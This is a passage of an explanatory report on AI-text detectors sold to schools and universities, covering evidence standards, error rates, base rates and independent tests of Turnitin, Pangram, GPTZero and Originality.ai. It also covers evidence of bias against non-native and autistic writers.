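# Why institutions keep buying AI assurance tools that lack scientific support

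## What is an AI assurance tool, and what would count as scientific support for it?

An AI assurance tool is a product or service that an institution buys to have reason to believe that AI is safe, or that people are not misusing it. The most familiar kind is the AI-text detector, software that estimates whether an AI model wrote a text. Schools and universities began buying detectors in 2023, a few months after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT, and teachers, students and researchers have argued about their accuracy ever since. A detector's score can lead to a misconduct case against a student, so an error can harm someone who had no say in the purchase.

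Detectors are part of a larger industry that also sells audits, safety tests and compliance software. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market and valued that market at about £1.01 billion in 2024. The roadmap describes the quality of what these companies sell as "currently unclear".

### What governments mean by assurance

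The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, a document, a product or an organisation. In AI assurance, that something is whether people can trust an AI system. Measuring means gathering data on how the system functions, including its performance in different contexts. Evaluating means judging its risks and effects, for instance against the benchmarks in a technical standard. Communicating means giving the findings to whoever needs them, in a report, a dashboard or eventually a certificate.

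American usage is more demanding. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, defines AI assurance in its *Glossary of Terms* (2024) as the product of practices that can give "justified confidence" that a system works in its context and as claimed. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. For example, it may do everything its vendor claims and still perform badly in a setting those claims don't cover.

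Read strictly, neither definition covers a detector, because a detector examines a student's essay and not an AI system. But the vocabulary is already broadening. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) points out that the British government now speaks of "assurance tools", meaning products that deliver assurance more or less automatically, such as a dashboard that compiles information on a company's compliance with the EU's AI law. A detector does a similar job. The university wants assurance that chatbots are not writing its students' coursework, and it pays for software that measures something and reports the result. The detector sold by Turnitin, best known for its plagiarism checker, gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, labels the sentences above a threshold as AI-written, and shows the teacher what percentage of the text they make up.

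A detector is itself an AI system, so the buyer can ask what NTIA would ask about any other AI system, which is whether it works in the buyer's own setting and as claimed. Unlike a mistaken bias audit, which misjudges software, a mistaken detector report wrongly implicates a person.

### Three grades of evidence

The clearest official account of what makes a detection method scientific comes from forensic science. In 2016 PCAST, the US president's council of science advisers, reviewed the methods examiners use to match fingerprints, bitemarks and bullets to a source. It concluded that such a method is valid only if researchers have tested it under conditions appropriate to its intended use and measured how often it gives the wrong answer. Training, long experience and professional custom cannot replace that measurement. Intuition is also unreliable. PCAST cited an experiment in which mock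 jurors estimated the rate of false fingerprint matches at about 1 in 5.5 million, when the FBI's own studies suggested roughly one in several hundred.

PCAST also set out what a good test requires. It must use many samples of known origin that are representative of real cases. The researchers must fix their analysis in advance, and the people who run or oversee the study must have no stake in the result. Other scientists must be able to inspect the data, and separate groups must reach similar conclusions. Firearms analysis fell short in 2016 because only one properly designed study of it existed.

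PCAST's reasoning applies to any tool that sorts cases into suspicious and innocent, though PCAST was not writing about software for schools. For a buyer, the evidence for such a tool comes in three grades.

The lowest level of support is the vendor's own figures. Turnitin says that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of fully human-written documents, and that before each new release it tests its model on more than 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT existed. This design is strong in one respect, because a paper's date is good evidence that no chatbot wrote it. But the company chooses the papers, sets the threshold and decides what to publish. According to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*, Turnitin declined to let the magazine test its service.

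Next is the independent test, designed and run by people the vendor neither pays nor directs. Groves and colleagues distinguish second-party assurance, where the assessor has a contract with the company under review, from third-party assurance, where there is no such contract, and note that people call both "independent audits". Here, only third-party assurance counts as independent. NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024) add that evaluators should disclose their methods so that others can assess the evaluation.

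The third grade is a local test, on the buyer's own kind of cases, people and settings.

A good result at one grade does not establish the next, and even the first gap can be wide. Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate. According to the *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), in which the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, summarised its complaint, the company had tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while its customers were submitting marketing copy. In testing, the detector was about 53% accurate on non-academic text. The complaint ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. Such a gap can arise without bad faith, because an accuracy figure that is correct for one kind of text may not hold for another.

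The second gap, between how a tool performs in an independent test and how it performs on the buyer's own cases, is easier to overlook. PCAST found two well-designed studies of fingerprint analysis. The rate of false matches could have been as high as 1 in 306 in one and 1 in 18 in the other. Someone who had read only the first would have had sound independent evidence and still badly underestimated how high the rate could be.

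The conditions of use also limit what a test of a detector can show. Turnitin's product needs at least 300 words of continuous prose and does not reliably handle bullet points or code, so its accuracy on long essays is weak evidence of its accuracy on lab reports. The product also changes. Turnitin's *AI writing detection model* release notes record updates in October 2025 and February 2026, and the company rebuilt the English model again in October 2026, so even a careful study from early 2025 measured software that the company no longer supplies. The AI models that generate the text change too. In November 2026, the newest models on Turnitin's list of those it can detect dated from March.

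### Error rates and the base rate

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Its false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it misses. To measure either rate, a tester runs the detector on texts whose origin is certain and counts the errors.

A teacher with a flagged essay has the reverse problem. The teacher can see the flag and wants to know the origin. What matters then is the predictive value of the flag, the share of flagged texts that AI really wrote. That share depends on both error rates and also on the base rate, the proportion of AI-written texts among all those checked. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches (one minus the false negative rate) and *f* the false positive rate, then

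predictive value = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays. AI wrote 100 of them, students wrote the other 900 themselves, and the detector catches 85 of the AI-written ones. That detection rate is realistic. Drozdowski's *Testing Turnitin's New AI Detector* reports an estimate by Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, that the product finds about 85% of AI writing and lets the rest through to keep false positives under 1%.

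| False positive rate | Honest essays flagged | AI-written essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 85 | about 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 85 | about 49% |
| 61% | 549 | 85 | about 13% |

The top row is roughly what Turnitin promises, and the 61% in the bottom row is a false-flag rate that researchers have reported for essays by non-native writers of English. The detector catches the same 85 essays in every row. The rows differ only in how many honest students it flags. Honest students outnumber the others nine to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false flags. At 10%, a teacher who trusted the flag would be wrong about half the time.

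A detector's flags are also less reliable in a department where fewer students submit AI-written essays, even if its error rates stay the same. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch 17 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others, so about 63% of its flags would be right.

Buyers seldom know their base rate, and they cannot work it out from the number of flags unless they know the tool's error rates. A year after launching its detector, Turnitin reported that about 11% of more than 200 million papers showed at least 20% AI writing. If the detector caught 85% of papers written with AI and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, then about 12% of all the papers were written with AI. If it caught the same 85% but wrongly flagged 10% of the others, the base rate would be little more than 1%, and about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

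### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

"99% accurate" normally means that a tool classifies 99 of every 100 texts correctly, counting human and AI-written texts together. If AI wrote 10 of 1,000 essays, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. If AI wrote 100 of them, a tool with 99% accuracy makes ten errors, which could be ten cheats missed or ten honest students accused. A buyer needs to know separately how often the tool flags human writing and how often it misses AI writing, measured on texts like the buyer's own. It also needs a rough estimate of the share of its texts that AI wrote.

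It is often unclear what a published percentage measures. When Turnitin launched its detector, Drozdowski gave the company's claim as 98% accuracy, and an instructional technologist at Johns Hopkins University took this to mean a 1 in 50 chance that a flagged text was human. EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool* quotes the company differently, as saying that the detector flags a text only at 98% confidence that AI wrote it. By that description, the 98% is a setting inside the product and does not directly measure how often the product errs.

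Chechitelli, in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, gave a "false positive rate" of around 4% for single sentences and explained it as the chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written. That chance is the share of flags that are wrong, or one minus the predictive value. A false positive rate is instead the number of wrong flags divided by the number of human-written sentences, highlighted or not. The two can differ widely. In the top row of the table, the false positive rate is 1%, but 9 of the 94 flags, nearly 10%, are wrong.

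Regulators can also be unclear about what an accuracy figure measures. In its notice on Workado, the FTC gives 53% as the share of non-academic *AI-generated* text that the detector classified correctly. In its press release, the FTC called 53% the accuracy rate on general-purpose content and said that the product did "no better than a coin toss". If the notice is right, the detector missed almost half of the AI text, but comparing it with a coin toss also requires knowing how much human text it flagged. A tool that caught 53% of AI text and flagged 1% of human text would be far better than a coin toss, though still far below the advertised 98%. The final order applies to Workado's claims whichever description is correct, because it requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any statement about effectiveness at the time it makes it.

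### How much a clean record proves

Many informal tests end with no errors. Drozdowski, who teaches writing at Johns Hopkins, gave Turnitin's detector one article of his own, one ChatGPT essay and one mixture. The detector scored the first two perfectly and the third roughly right, and he called the technology "remarkably accurate".

Surgeons who reported operations without a single death once drew a similar conclusion. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) answered them with the rule of three in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If no errors occur in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is about 3/*n*. With a true error rate *p*, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which for small *p* is about 3/*n*.

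If a tool flags none of 30 human-written essays, the result is therefore still compatible with a false positive rate of about 10%. With 100 essays, that upper limit falls to 3%. A university with a policy cap (the highest false positive rate it will accept) of 1% needs about 300 essays with no false flags before its own test supports the purchase. A single false flag among the 300 raises the limit to roughly 1.6%. The approximation is meant for samples above 30, but the exact calculation works for any number. For Drozdowski's one human-written article, the limit is 95%, so his test ruled out only false positive rates above that.

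The trials must also be independent. Three hundred essays by ten students provide much less evidence than three hundred essays by three hundred students, because whatever in one student's style triggers the detector will probably trigger it again. A large sample also doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population. Turnitin's figure is based on 700,000 papers, so its chance error is negligible, but it holds for academic papers written before ChatGPT, and a first-year student's 310-word reflection on a work placement may be a different kind of text.

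## How accurate are AI-text detectors in 2026?

The best commercial detectors now make few errors on texts written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI model, but they do worse on texts that mix human and AI writing. The largest independent tests did not include Turnitin's detector, which many universities buy, and none of those tests used ordinary coursework.

### How detectors work

AI-text detectors estimate who wrote a text from its wording alone. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) object in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that nobody can verify the estimate. When a plagiarism checker finds a match, by contrast, a teacher can compare the student's essay with the copied source.

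Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. They run it through a language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots, which at every point in a text gives each possible next word a probability. The detector records the probability of the word that the writer actually chose. It then combines these probabilities into the text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds the words. For a text of *N* words, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to word *i* after reading the words before it,

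perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

GPTZero relies on two measures, perplexity and burstiness, according to a 2026 test of detectors by Epoch AI, a research institute. Perplexity is higher when a language model gives the words in a text lower probabilities. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. AI models tend to choose likely words, so their texts tend to have low perplexity. Burstiness is how much the perplexity varies across the text. People often follow a plain sentence with an odd one, while AI prose is more even. A text with low and even perplexity therefore gets a high AI score. Some people also write plain, conventional prose, so the method can give their work a high AI score too.

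Other companies, including Pangram and Originality.ai, train a classifier. They have a neural network score many texts whose origin they know, and the training procedure adjusts the network slightly whenever a score is wrong. Nobody specifies which features the network should use, so it may rely on patterns that no one could name. Pangram also uses "hard-negative mining", which means searching for human texts that the current version misclassifies as AI and training the next version on them. A classifier can fail on a kind of writing or an AI model that its training texts did not include.

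Both methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. With a higher threshold, a detector wrongly flags fewer honest writers but misses more AI text. Its error rate therefore holds only for the threshold at which it was measured.

### The early record

OpenAI had little success with its own detectors. It released one in 2019 for text from its GPT-2 model and put the accuracy at 95%, but later evaluations found much lower rates, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Its next detector, which it withdrew in 2023, caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, figures that StartWebTools' *How Good Are AI Detection Tools* repeats. At those rates, if AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector would flag 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the human-written ones.

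Other products of that period were also weak. Weber-Wulff and colleagues (2023) compared 14 tools and found that none reached 80% accuracy and only five exceeded 70%. Perkins and colleagues (2024) tested six detectors on 805 samples, including AI text they had altered to avoid detection, and advised against using the tools to decide misconduct cases. Geoffrey Fowler tried Turnitin's detector on 16 samples before its 2023 launch, and it got more than half of them at least partly wrong (*Detecting AI May Be Impossible. That's a Big Problem For Teachers*, The Washington Post).

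These results are for software that companies have since replaced, though critics of detectors still cite them. The newer tests are a better guide to the detectors a school can buy now.

### Three newer tests

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020. Half came from novels, and the rest were news articles, blogs, résumés, product reviews and restaurant reviews. For every passage, four AI models each wrote a counterpart of similar length and content. The researchers then ran the human and AI passages through Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and RoBERTa, a free classifier trained on GPT-2 output.

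With each tool's threshold set at the middle of its scale, Pangram flagged none of the human-written passages, Originality.ai about 0.1% and GPTZero about 0.7%. RoBERTa flagged 95%, so its results can't support an accusation of AI use. Pangram and GPTZero each missed at most 3% of the AI-written passages. Originality.ai missed 3% of the passages by Gemini 2.0 Flash but 37% of those by Claude Opus 4.

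Jabarian and Imas also report a second, better set of results, using the best threshold for each tool in each genre. With these thresholds, Originality.ai missed at most 5% of the AI passages in every genre. But Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages they scored the tools on, and the best threshold varied widely between genres. Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A school that applies one threshold to everything its students write should expect results closer to the first set.

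The researchers conclude that only Pangram can meet a policy cap of 0.5% on false flags without losing accuracy. Their sample is large enough to support this for the genres they tested. With no false flags in 1,992 passages, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the false-flag rate at about 0.15%. The sample is too small for the strictest cap they tried, 0.01%, which Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed to The Washington Post as the standard for any detector used on students. Showing that a detector meets that standard would take about 30,000 human texts with no false flags.

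Passage length also affected accuracy. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% in one genre and GPTZero's reached 3.3%. When software was used to disguise AI writing, GPTZero missed around half or more of the passages in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones.

Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on sale in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three AI models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote 594 passages. Half answered a plain request of a few words, and half imitated a particular author's style.

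| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| AI passages missed, plain request, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI passages missed, imitated style, of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| Scientific passages among those 297 missed, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

The detectors caught almost all AI text written in response to a plain request. When the models imitated an author, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the passages overall and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini. Pangram and GPTZero can also return a "mixed" verdict, meaning part human and part AI, which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

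The absence of false flags on the 495 human-written passages is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because each of the 99 authors contributed five. If the passages were independent trials, the upper limit on the false-flag rate would be 0.6%. But if a detector always treats one author's passages alike, there are only 99 independent trials and the limit is 3%.

Originality.ai's 19 false positives in Epoch AI's test show how poorly a detector's result in one test can predict its result in another. Sixteen were in fiction, where the tool flagged 10% of the human passages. In Jabarian and Imas's earlier test, it flagged about 0.1% of a collection that was half novels. Those novels dated from before 2000, while Epoch AI used published short fiction, and the company may have changed the product between the tests.

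### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

The third test is more useful to a university because it examined applicants' essays rather than the work of professional writers. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, each with at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. They ran the essays through GPTZero, which gave them free access, and through Pangram.

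The applications covered six years. The first three deadlines fell before ChatGPT was in general use, the last of them one day after its release. The researchers could therefore assume that people had written all the essays from 2020 to 2022 and count every flag on them as a mistake. The ranges below give the lowest and highest figures for those three years.

| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one false flag |
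|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

If a university acts only on the firmest verdict, both products are very accurate on these essays. If it also acts on "mixed" verdicts, the error rate rises roughly tenfold or more. In Epoch AI's test, neither product made an error on established authors' writing or returned a "mixed" verdict on a human passage. Isley and colleagues used earlier versions, which may explain part of the difference, but they also tested essays by applicants rather than established authors.

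The right-hand column matters because students hand in more than one piece of work. If a detector wrongly flags 2.8% of essays and its errors are independent, a student who submits five essays has a 13% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once (1 − 0.972⁵). The observed figure for 2022 was slightly lower, at 11.9%, as expected if the errors cluster on certain writers. Over a whole degree, a small error rate per essay could affect a large share of honest students.

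Formatting also affected the detectors' results. Before their main analysis, Isley and colleagues removed page headers, essay prompts and stray formatting marks from the files. This changed the classification of 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to non-AI. Epoch AI likewise removed titles and headings so that its results would depend on the prose. A university that uploads student files without this cleanup may get worse results than either test.

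The study cannot measure how much AI writing the detectors missed, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI. But it does show how much the share of wrong flags depends on how common AI writing is. In 2025 GPTZero classified 29% of the essays as AI-written with high confidence. If its false positive rate was still no higher than 0.3%, at most about 1% of those flags were wrong.

This method works only on old texts. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 14.9% of academic abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. The paper reports these as "flag rates" rather than errors because some of the researchers may have used AI. The detectors flagged abstracts far more often outside science and technology than within them. *Trusting AI to Detect AI*, a study of detectors in education, found instead that technical subjects are at a disadvantage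 because their writing is formulaic. Evidence from one department may therefore not apply to another.

### What is known about Turnitin

None of these three tests included Turnitin. Limited access is one reason. In 2023, only paying educational institutions could use Turnitin's detector, according to The Washington Post, and Feizi and his colleagues did not include it in their study of detectors that year. The closest any of the three tests came to coursework was admissions essays, and few students polish a weekly assignment as much as applicants polish a personal statement.

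Turnitin's claim of a false positive rate below 1% applies only to documents in which the detector finds more than 20% AI writing, so it does not cover a human-written essay that scores 15%. Turnitin (2023) explained this limit seven weeks after the launch, after testing the detector on 800,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT and finding that false positives were more common at scores below 20%. The company published no error rate for these lower scores. It first marked them with an asterisk as less reliable, and since July 2024 it has shown only the asterisk, with no number or highlighting, for scores from 1% to 19%.

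In the same announcement, Turnitin conceded that its detector was producing different results in real use than in the laboratory. False positives were more common in the first and last few sentences of a document, so Turnitin changed how it counts those sentences. It also raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300. Turnitin later tested the detector on two groups of writers and found false positive rates slightly above 1% even on texts of at least 300 words, though the difference from 1% was not statistically significant. The rate was significantly higher on shorter texts.

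Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, reaffirmed in Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026) that the company accepts missing more AI text to make fewer unfounded accusations. The current size of that trade-off is harder to establish because Turnitin promised to catch more AI writing at a low false positive rate in its October 2025 and February 2026 release notes, but gave no figures in either.

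Outside researchers have tested Turnitin, but only on small samples. In a study reported by Times Higher Education, Lucky Atamhenwan, a Central Queensland University academic and AI company founder, submitted 81 essays to Turnitin. It flagged none of the fully human ones. Even if all 81 had been human, that result would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 3.7%.

Hadra and colleagues (2026) tested whether Turnitin and Originality.ai could sort 192 texts, including essays by students of English as a foreign language, into human, AI and hybrid. Turnitin classified 61% correctly and Originality.ai 69%. The errors include hybrid texts labelled human, so Turnitin's 39% error rate is not the share of students it falsely accuses. Turnitin recognised 31% of the hybrids and Originality.ai 2%. Averaged over the three categories, Turnitin's accuracy was 51% and Originality.ai's was 60%.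 Without the hybrids, these averages rise to about 61% and 89%, so hybrids account for most of Originality.ai's poor result, while Turnitin also had trouble with purely human and purely AI texts.

Another 2026 study suggests that detectors with few false positives may still miss papers written entirely by AI. edCircuit's *AI Detection in Schools* describes the study as a comparison of four popular detectors that found fewer false positives than several earlier studies. Turnitin, one of the four, gave none of 40 graduate theses from before ChatGPT a score of 20% or more. But it also gave none of 40 fully AI-written papers a score that high. Of those papers, 21 scored 0%, and the other 19 showed only an asterisk. The papers came from an AI research tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On average, Pangram attributed 86% of their text to AI and GPTZero only 14%, although GPTZero caught nearly all the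 plain AI passages in Epoch AI's test.

These studies suggest that Turnitin seldom flags fully human work of the usual length and can miss a lot of AI writing, which fits the company's stated priorities. But the samples are too small to confirm a false positive rate below 1%, and the studies tested versions that Turnitin has since updated.

Literature reviews do not establish how accurate current detectors are. MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026) reported that a review of 90 studies, published in the journal *Discover Education* in October 2026, found frequent classification errors and large differences between products. This is a second-hand account from a news agency, and the article links to a company selling a detector. The studies date from 2020 to 2026 and cover several generations of software, some older than ChatGPT, so the review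 supports the general point that products differ but provides little evidence about any product now on sale. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a blog post from a British higher-education think tank, similarly concludes that there is no universal accuracy figure. It mentions one of the few tests on real coursework, in which 160 student assignments produced no false positives. That result is encouraging, but it is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.9%.

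### When a text is partly AI-written

All these error rates assume that a text was written either by a person or by AI, but much student work now involves both. A student may write an essay and have a chatbot correct the grammar, or ask a chatbot for an outline and write the sentences alone. There is no agreed point at which such an essay becomes "AI-written".

A detector's percentage score is ambiguous. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, asks what "98% AI-generated" means. It could be the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some stage, or the fraction of the text that looks like AI. If a student wrote every paragraph and then had a chatbot rephrase them all, the essay could deserve a low score under the first meaning and a high score under the other two.

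Detectors differ in how they score human writing that AI has edited. GPTZero's "AI" category includes human writing that an AI model has rewritten. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (2025) tested several detectors on abstracts that people had written and AI had then improved. One version of Originality.ai gave these texts an average score of 97%, compared with 38% from GPTZero and 21% from ZeroGPT. These figures come from Originality.ai's *AI Studies* page, where the company presents its high score as a success. That is right if the goal is to detect any use of AI, but a score like ZeroGPT's may be better for someone who wants to know whether the student did the work.

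Detectors are also poor at estimating how much of a text AI wrote. In Atamhenwan's study, Turnitin often overestimated the AI share of essays that were 15% to 40% AI-written and consistently underestimated it in those above 70%. Its scores could therefore make students who used a chatbot lightly and those who used it heavily look more alike than they were.

Even human editing can change a detector's score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional English-language editing, using 13 detectors. Editing raised the AI scores from some detectors and lowered those from others for the same text, and in 7 of the 13 the change was large enough to matter in practice. This is relevant to the separate dispute over whether detectors are fair to non-native writers.

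Jabarian and Imas recommend that schools set a strict cap on false positives, so that a student who only corrects grammar with AI is unlikely to be flagged. A strict cap also lets more AI writing through. To catch partial use, a school that forbids all use of AI would have to act on "mixed" verdicts and low scores, which had the most false positives in the admissions-essay study and Turnitin's own tests.

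## Do detectors wrongly flag non-native writers more often?

Some detectors do wrongly flag non-native writers more often. In 2023, seven popular detectors flagged as AI-written most of the English-test essays that researchers collected from a Chinese forum, but very few essays by American schoolchildren. Recent versions of GPTZero and Pangram show no such gap on admissions essays. For many other products, including Turnitin's, the evidence is old or comes from the vendor.

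### The study that raised the question

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven widely used detectors on human-written essays. They took 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, from a Chinese educational forum and compared them with 88 essays by American eighth-graders, usually aged 13 or 14.

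On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays, compared with about 5% of the American essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one, so a teacher who kept trying detectors until one flagged an essay would have found grounds to accuse almost every writer.

The researchers attributed the difference to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. People who write in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words and simpler sentence structures, which makes their prose easier to predict. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others. Liang and colleagues found the same tendency in the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking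 countries had lower perplexity, even after the researchers controlled for reviewers' ratings of the papers.

When the researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%, and only one essay was still flagged by all seven detectors. When they asked it to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

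The result for the American essays is weaker evidence because ChatGPT had rewritten them, so a detector that flagged them was arguably right. The TOEFL result is stronger because ChatGPT's changes should have made those essays look more like AI writing, yet the share flagged fell by about four-fifths. Word choice clearly had a large effect on these detectors, whether a person or ChatGPT had chosen the words.

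### How far the result extends

Chance can't explain a difference between 5% and 61%, even with samples this small. But the two groups differed in age, country and task as well as language, so it is less clear what the samples represent. People preparing for a standardised test may learn set phrases and essay structures, which would make their writing predictable whatever their first language. The word-choice experiment shows that vocabulary matters, but not how much of the original gap came from writing in a second language and how much from writing for a test.

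According to Turnitin, all 91 TOEFL essays were also shorter than 150 words, half the minimum its detector now requires.

The main reason for caution today is the choice of detectors. Liang and colleagues noted that most of the seven relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and that detectors built on newer models might perform differently. Because most of them shared a model, their agreement on an essay was also weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent detectors would have been.

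People still cite the 2023 result to describe detectors in general. HEPI's blog post uses it to argue that the students least able to cope with an accusation are the most likely to face one. Liang's doctoral dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2026), reprints the study and presents the bias as a consequence of institutions adopting detectors. The study is good evidence that detectors can be severely biased in this way, but it can't show whether a product on sale in 2026 is.

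### Turnitin's reply

Turnitin's detector was not among the seven. Annie Chechitelli, the company's product chief, said in The Markup's *AI detection tools falsely accuse international students of cheating* (2023) that the detector should not share the bias because its training data included writing by multilingual students and by English speakers outside the US.

The company then ran its own test, which David Adamson, Turnitin's principal machine learning scientist, described in a blog post in October 2023. For both native and non-native writers, it sampled up to 2,000 texts of 150 to 300 words and up to 2,000 longer ones. The texts came from three research collections that the company had not used for training, including the collection of American school essays from which Liang and colleagues had drawn their comparison group.

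On texts of at least 300 words, the difference in how often native and non-native writers were wrongly flagged was small and not statistically significant, but it was larger on shorter texts. Turnitin concluded that its detector has no significant bias on texts long enough for it to score.

The test was much larger than Liang and colleagues', and it compared texts of similar length from the two groups. But when errors are this rare, a "not significant" result doesn't rule out a real difference. With 2,000 texts per group, the detector could have flagged 20 by native writers and 32 by non-native writers without the difference reaching significance. The test could therefore have missed a 60% higher risk for non-native writers, though not a gap as wide as the one in the 2023 study.

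Pooling all texts over 300 words may also hide a bias just above that limit, since a bias visible at 280 words may still exist at 320. Turnitin acknowledged that most of its texts by non-native writers were short persuasive or informative pieces, and that it had no comparable collection of full-length university work. Its results are therefore least informative about long essays, which are what universities mostly use the product to check. The figures are also Turnitin's own, and they describe a version of the software that it has since replaced.

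### The same manuscripts before and after editing

*Style as a Confound* compares each document with an edited version of itself. This avoids the problem that two groups of writers may differ in more than their native language. The researchers obtained 135,389 documents by non-native writers from Wordvice, a company that sells English editing, along with the versions corrected by its native-speaker editors. Just over half came from academic editing and more than a third from the editing of admissions documents.

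They ran both versions through 13 detectors. For the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use, they counted every flag as a false positive. The table shows eight of the detectors.

| Detector | Original versions flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
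| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% on the same human-written documents. The edits made Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ more likely to flag a document and MAGE less likely. Another table in the paper shows these three changes in the same directions but with somewhat different sizes. The effect grew with the amount of editing. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.03 in the most lightly edited fifth of the documents and by about 0.21 in the most heavily edited fifth.

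These results complicate the explanation that Liang and colleagues gave. If non-native prose is more predictable, corrections by a native speaker should make it less so, and detectors that measure predictability should flag it less. In this study, those detectors' scores instead moved slightly towards AI. The researchers suggest that editing may make a text easier to predict. Both accounts could be true, because second-language writing may have a smaller vocabulary, which makes it more predictable, but also more grammatical errors and odd phrasing, which make it less so. In the 2023 experiment, ChatGPT was told to improve the vocabulary, whereas Wordvice's editors mainly corrected errors and awkward wording.

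The highest rates in the table are hard to interpret. The researchers converted each detector's output to a common scale and applied the same threshold, 0.5, to all of them. They warn that other thresholds could give different rates, so a figure of 100% may reflect the conversion as much as the method. The study also has no native-speaker group, so it can't show whether the detectors flag non-native writers more often. RoBERTa's 93% is very high, but a free RoBERTa detector also wrongly flagged a large share of the human texts in Jabarian and Imas's test, which suggests that the detector fails on writers in general.

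All 13 detectors are publicly available research tools, not commercial products of the kind universities buy. One of the three authors, Gahye Jeong, works for Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited writing. The study is therefore better evidence that detectors differ widely than that any detector universities buy is unfair.

### Autistic writers

Some autistic students and academics have raised a similar concern, saying that people mistake their formal or repetitive style for AI writing. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* tested this claim on about 60,000 Reddit posts. Roughly speaking, it compared posts in forums for autistic people with similar posts in general forums.

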